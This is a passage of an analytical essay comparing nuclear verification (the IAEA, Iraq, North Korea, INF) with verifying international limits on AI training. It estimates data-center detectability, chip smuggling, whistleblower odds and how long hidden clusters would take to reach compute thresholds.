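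The table also leaves out any program that nobody has discovered, so a system that missed half of all attempts could still appear perfect. Baker gives two reasons to think that few such nuclear programs remain secret. States want weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, which they gain only if others know about the weapons. New leaders also sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. Of the ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to say so.

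The first reason is weaker for AI, because a government that secretly trained a powerful model could use it for research, espionage or cyberattacks without revealing it.

Baker also examines the three US-Soviet and US-Russian missile treaties with extensive inspections, and finds a single allegation of serious secret cheating, over a Russian missile that broke the INF Treaty. The United States made the accusation about five years after development began and roughly two years before Russia finished testing. Five years after the accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, so the warning came before it had gained much. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate.

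### False alarms and the problem of proving absence

The opposite error is to accuse a state that has stopped cheating. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. Their evidence included aluminum tubes that most agencies thought were for centrifuges, and the US government cited reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November and by March 2003 had found no sign of a revived program. They judged that the tubes were probably for rockets and that documents describing a uranium deal with Niger were forgeries. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

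The inspectors were right and the intelligence agencies were wrong, the reverse of what had happened before 1991. The inspectors' earlier failure was part of why their findings persuaded so few people in Washington. Iraq had once hidden a large program beside inspected buildings and had obstructed inspectors through much of the 1990s, so officials could read each empty building as a sign of better concealment.

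Searches that find nothing can lower the estimated chance of a hidden program but cannot rule one out. Suppose a government believes there is a 30% chance that a rival has a secret site, and that each search would find such a site half the time. One search that finds nothing should lower its estimate to about 18%, and three should lower it to about 5%. The 5% figure holds only if the searches are independent. If the site is deep underground and all three searches rely on satellite images, the second and third add almost no information.

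The IAEA faces this difficulty in many countries that nobody accuses of anything. For 2021, its evaluation of whether undeclared material or activities existed was still open for 60 of the 132 states that had both agreements in force. The European Union's figures for June 2026 imply 63 of 138, so the share was about 45% both times. An open evaluation means only that the IAEA has not ruled out secret work, but after nearly thirty years of Additional Protocols, that is still the case in almost half of the states that accept them.

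### How much certainty to demand

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes talks in early 1963 between the United States and the Soviet Union on a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so some on-site inspections seemed necessary. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that would have needed inspectors.

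Daley then considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run above a set size. His main claim is that solving one verification problem can make another worse. More access gives more assurance but also exposes secrets that a rival could exploit. Daley takes this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this tension explains why arms control is so rare. Limiting access protects the secrets but leaves doubt, which opponents at home can use to demand still more access. Better AI tools for analyzing the data would help inspectors detect violations, but would also let them infer more about everything else.

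*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) starts with the fears that make governments demand so much of verification. Panda and McKeon argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking and planning. American planners never quite stopped fearing a Soviet first strike, and the equivalent fears in AI are that a superintelligent system will escape control or that a rival will cross some threshold first. They expect politics, more than technology, to remain the main obstacle to verification.

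The case of Iraq in 2003 supports their advice, because a government that insists on ruling out the worst case can always find a reason to distrust a clean inspection. The advice is harder to follow if a single missed violation could be disastrous, as supporters of a halt to frontier AI believe. They want a treaty in order to prevent that worst case. The IAEA's significant quantities and inspection intervals could help narrow the disagreement, because they set in advance how large a loss of nuclear material matters and how soon inspectors need to detect it. Parties to an AI treaty could do the same for computing power, but they would need to agree on how much is dangerous, which experts still dispute.

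The INF Treaty had a commission where the two sides could discuss their suspicions, but it failed to settle the dispute that ended the treaty in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that states should use such bodies early and, where possible, in confidence, because positions harden once an accusation is public.

### Detecting a violation and stopping it

North Korea's program was detected early. Within months of its first inspections in 1992, the IAEA had evidence that the country's declaration was false, and its Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April 1993. North Korea conducted its first nuclear test more than thirteen years later. In the meantime, other governments negotiated and imposed some sanctions, and the United States considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994. The Agreed Framework held back plutonium production for eight years, but neither it nor the other measures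 stopped the program.

The NPT also allows a party to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. When North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice, because it had suspended its 1993 withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

In Iran, governments turned to force, which destroyed the known enrichment plants but left inspectors unable to say where the most dangerous material is. Daley proposes that the parties to an AI agreement decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. They might have much less time to work out a response than governments had with North Korea, because a large training run can take only months.

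## Whether a secret AI data center is easier or harder to hide than an enrichment plant

A large AI data center is much harder to hide than an enrichment plant, but a small one is probably easier. Large data centers use far more electricity, and they need chips that only a few companies can make. But data centers shed no uranium dust, and thousands of lawful buildings look just like them. The less training a treaty allows, the smaller the sites inspectors would have to find.

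### Power and heat

Centrifuges need surprisingly little electricity. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), using this formula:

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed (the uranium that goes in), and p, w and f are their shares of uranium-235. One significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, is contained in about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. A plant that leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste needs about 6,060 kg of natural uranium and about 5,400 SWU to make that amount.

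The enrichment industry commonly puts the energy use of modern centrifuges at about 50 kWh per SWU. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year therefore takes about 270,000 kWh, an average load of 31 kW. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 MW, roughly 4,200 times as much. At that rate, about 24 H100s would use as much power as the centrifuges.

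Less efficient centrifuges would narrow the gap but not close it. Even at ten times the energy per SWU, the plant would need only about 0.3 MW, too little to make a site such as Fordow, which Iran built inside a mountain, stand out on the electricity grid. Enrichment was easier to spot when plants used gaseous diffusion, the method that centrifuges replaced. Diffusion used about 2,500 kWh per SWU, so the same output would have taken about 1.5 MW.

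Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory in satellite images: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The largest of the 96 AI data centers that Epoch AI covers, an Amazon-owned site in Indiana, has computing equipment that can draw 1,037 MW.

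### Few companies can make the chips

A state can make centrifuges at home, as Iran did, but advanced AI chips are much harder to make in secret. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a narrow supply chain: the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, or probably in the next few years. As a last resort, the parties to a treaty could halt production at the few factories that exist.

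In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander is optimistic about finding hidden AI chips. Plan A, which he helped write, is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China jointly control AI development. Alexander argues that most chips are in data centers the size of small cities, and that sales records would lead to the rest. The forecasters estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast about the plan, say that about 99% of AI computing capacity is in large data centers that states could declare.

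These figures assume that governments cooperate and companies share their records. A state that intends to cheat would declare most of its data centers and leave out a few, so inspectors also need to know what they could find without its help.

### What outsiders can see

To examine how conspicuous data centers of different sizes are, Koopmanschap and Barten compared manufacturers' specifications for cooling equipment with American surveys of commercial buildings and estimates of how many data centers exist.

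| Size in H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Visible cooling | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building of about 2,000 m² | Few buildings of that size, though smelters and cryptocurrency mines have similar power use |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
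| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | Equipment found on 43% of US commercial buildings |

Joshua Clymer's classifier (2025), a program that picks out data centers in satellite images, found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Citing this test, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure comes from a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

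For a search of a whole country, 10 MW may be an optimistic detection threshold. Analysts have to know where to point the satellite as well as how to recognize a data center in a picture. Software that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would produce a thousand false leads for every million buildings. Epoch AI, whose analysts do this work professionally, warns that it may be missing many data centers below 100 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* covers only sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack clear visual features. Some large sites are also hard to spot. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips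 use more power in the same space.

Deliberate concealment makes the search harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Baker and colleagues also doubt that satellite images would reveal data centers that are underwater or otherwise well hidden. Ground sensors can detect vibration from cooling equipment, even at an underground site. Because someone has to place them nearby, they can help confirm a suspicion but are of little use for searching a country.

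### Why a small data center could be easier to hide

An inspector who reaches a secret data center may still learn less than one who reaches an enrichment plant. Chips leave no trace comparable to uranium particles, so an inspector can learn little from an emptied data center about what its owner did there.

Lawful data centers also provide much more cover than lawful enrichment plants. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, roughly the power of 100 H100s, compared with about 1,300 sites under IAEA safeguards. From outside, a building that trains a forbidden model can look just like one that runs a bank's software. The Federation of American Scientists notes that researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubt the value of satellite images because the images do not readily show how many chips a building holds or of what type. The Federation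 replies that images can still provide rough estimates of capacity and an independent check on construction. In its case studies of data centers in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and Memphis, Tennessee, company announcements did not always match the images. Such checks are most useful once inspectors know which building to watch.

A state might also spread a training run over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centers work as one, and warn that inspectors may have to monitor sites with only about 5,000 chips. This is one reason they would track chips instead of "hoping to detect secret data centers".

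*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much lower cutoff, requiring registration of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence development. A MIRI researcher later simulated training spread over sites too small to register, which led MIRI to tighten the rule. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concludes that under the tighter rule, a frontier-scale run of this kind would need tens of thousands of sites. Technicians would have to visit every one, so the project would be "highly unlikely" to stay secret. The simulator extrapolates from published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried, but the number of sites leaves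 a wide margin for error. MIRI also assumes that governments have already located most of the world's chips.

A more lasting problem is that computing needs fall as algorithms improve, whereas the IAEA has used the same 25 kg figure for decades. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other parts of verification do. Inspectors can monitor known chips however low the limit falls, but smaller hidden sites are harder to find. Alexander is optimistic about finding chips today, but says agreements between distrustful states will become impossible once people can train dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns.

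Vadim Kozyulin, a senior researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Russia's foreign ministry, doubts that anyone can control AI's spread even now. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he calls verification of a comprehensive ban "practically impossible" in technical terms, citing the secrecy of advanced projects, the large number of users, and the speed with which AI spreads into other systems. These are good reasons to doubt a ban on all AI, but they apply less to a limit on large training runs, which for now need thousands of chips in one place or a conspicuous number of small sites.

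### Chips that nobody has located

Many more chips have a known owner than a known location. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. Its analysts work from chip sellers' accounts, industry estimates and news of large purchases, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But a company in one country may keep its chips in another, and sales figures don't show which building they are in.

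404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that in November 2025 Epoch AI had located data centers holding only about 15% of the total. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A small group using mostly public sources was therefore able to make rapid progress. However, it was looking for buildings that nobody had tried to hide, mostly in the United States, where companies must often file public permits. Its progress is weak evidence of how quickly inspectors could find a secret site in a closed country.

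Epoch AI could not assign 4.5 million chips to a particular company. It attributed about 1.1 million of these to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller cloud companies, research laboratories and others, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would trace most of them and leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

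The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates, one based on indictments and news reports about chips that had left lawful supply chains, and the other on the number and size of sellers in China's gray market. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed.

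The central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's stock, twice the share that Plan A's forecasters expect to escape detection. The two figures could be compatible, because investigators might trace some smuggled chips and China might declare others when it joined a treaty. But the American government could not tell from its own export records whether that declaration was complete. Inspectors faced the same problem with North Korea's first declaration of its plutonium, but they had samples to test it against.

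### Researchers and whistleblowers

A secret project also needs people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to monitor. It lists 28 possible methods, including interviews, auditors inside AI companies and undercover operations. For finding covert projects, it gives the highest priority to whistleblowers and suggests offering them rewards and asylum for their families. An American program that rewards reports of financial misconduct, for example, pays 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

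Monitoring people could catch work that searches for hardware would miss. Scher cites an analysis by his colleague Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the new algorithms behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find clusters that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project to build a frontier model eventually needs more chips and becomes easier to notice.

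The chance that a whistleblower exposes a secret project depends heavily on the size of the team. Suppose each member has a 0.1% chance per year of reporting the project, independently of the others. The chance that someone reports it within a year is then 63% for a team of 1,000 and about 10% for a team of 100. Real chances also depend on fear and loyalty. Iraq's secret nuclear program employed thousands of people, yet it stayed hidden from the IAEA for about a decade.

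If AI takes over most AI research, monitoring people will reveal less. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. But inspectors could monitor AI systems at declared sites far more closely than they could ethically monitor people. That would help at known companies, but not with a hidden data center where AI systems do most of the work and a few trusted engineers maintain them.

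### How long a hidden site would need

A hidden data center is dangerous only if it can finish a forbidden training run before anyone finds and stops it. One H100 can do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second at its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. If training keeps the chips busy at 40% of that speed, a reasonable assumption for a large run, then 10,000 H100s do:

10,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^18 operations a second

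Proposed treaties differ widely on how large a training run to allow. Koopmanschap and Barten list strict limits of 10^24 operations (Scher and colleagues), 10^25 (Al Ramiah and colleagues) and 10^27 (Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre). For comparison, outside estimates suggest that GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach each limit.

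| Hidden H100s | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 660,000 | 1 hour | 11 hours | 6 weeks |

The last row uses the central estimate for smuggled chips and assumes that a state could gather them all at one site. These times could be shorter, because Epoch AI reports that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit arithmetic, which H100s do twice as fast. Spreading the chips over several sites would slow the work.

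The IAEA's one-month inspection interval for highly enriched uranium would be just about short enough to catch a cluster of 10,000 chips before a training run passed a limit of 10^25 operations. If the limit were 10^24, a state could finish ten runs of 10^24 operations between monthly visits. Inspectors could visit dozens of times before a run reached a limit of 10^27. But the IAEA makes these visits only to declared sites. A hidden data center is better compared to the secret nuclear work in Iraq and Iran, which went unnoticed for many years.

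Better algorithms could also shorten the eight years in the table. If they halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a secret project with 10,000 chips could wait two and a half years, train for about another year and a half, and reach the same ability after four years instead of eight. To prevent this, the parties would have to restrict research or keep lowering the limit, and a lower limit would require inspectors to find smaller sites.

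The time a state needs to reach a given compute limit depends on how many chips it hid before the agreement began. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a state that had hidden 100,000 H100s would need ten months, and one that had hidden 10,000 would need eight years. Inspectors would have ten times as long to search for the smaller cluster, but it would also be harder to see from space, so governments could not count on satellites to find it in that time.
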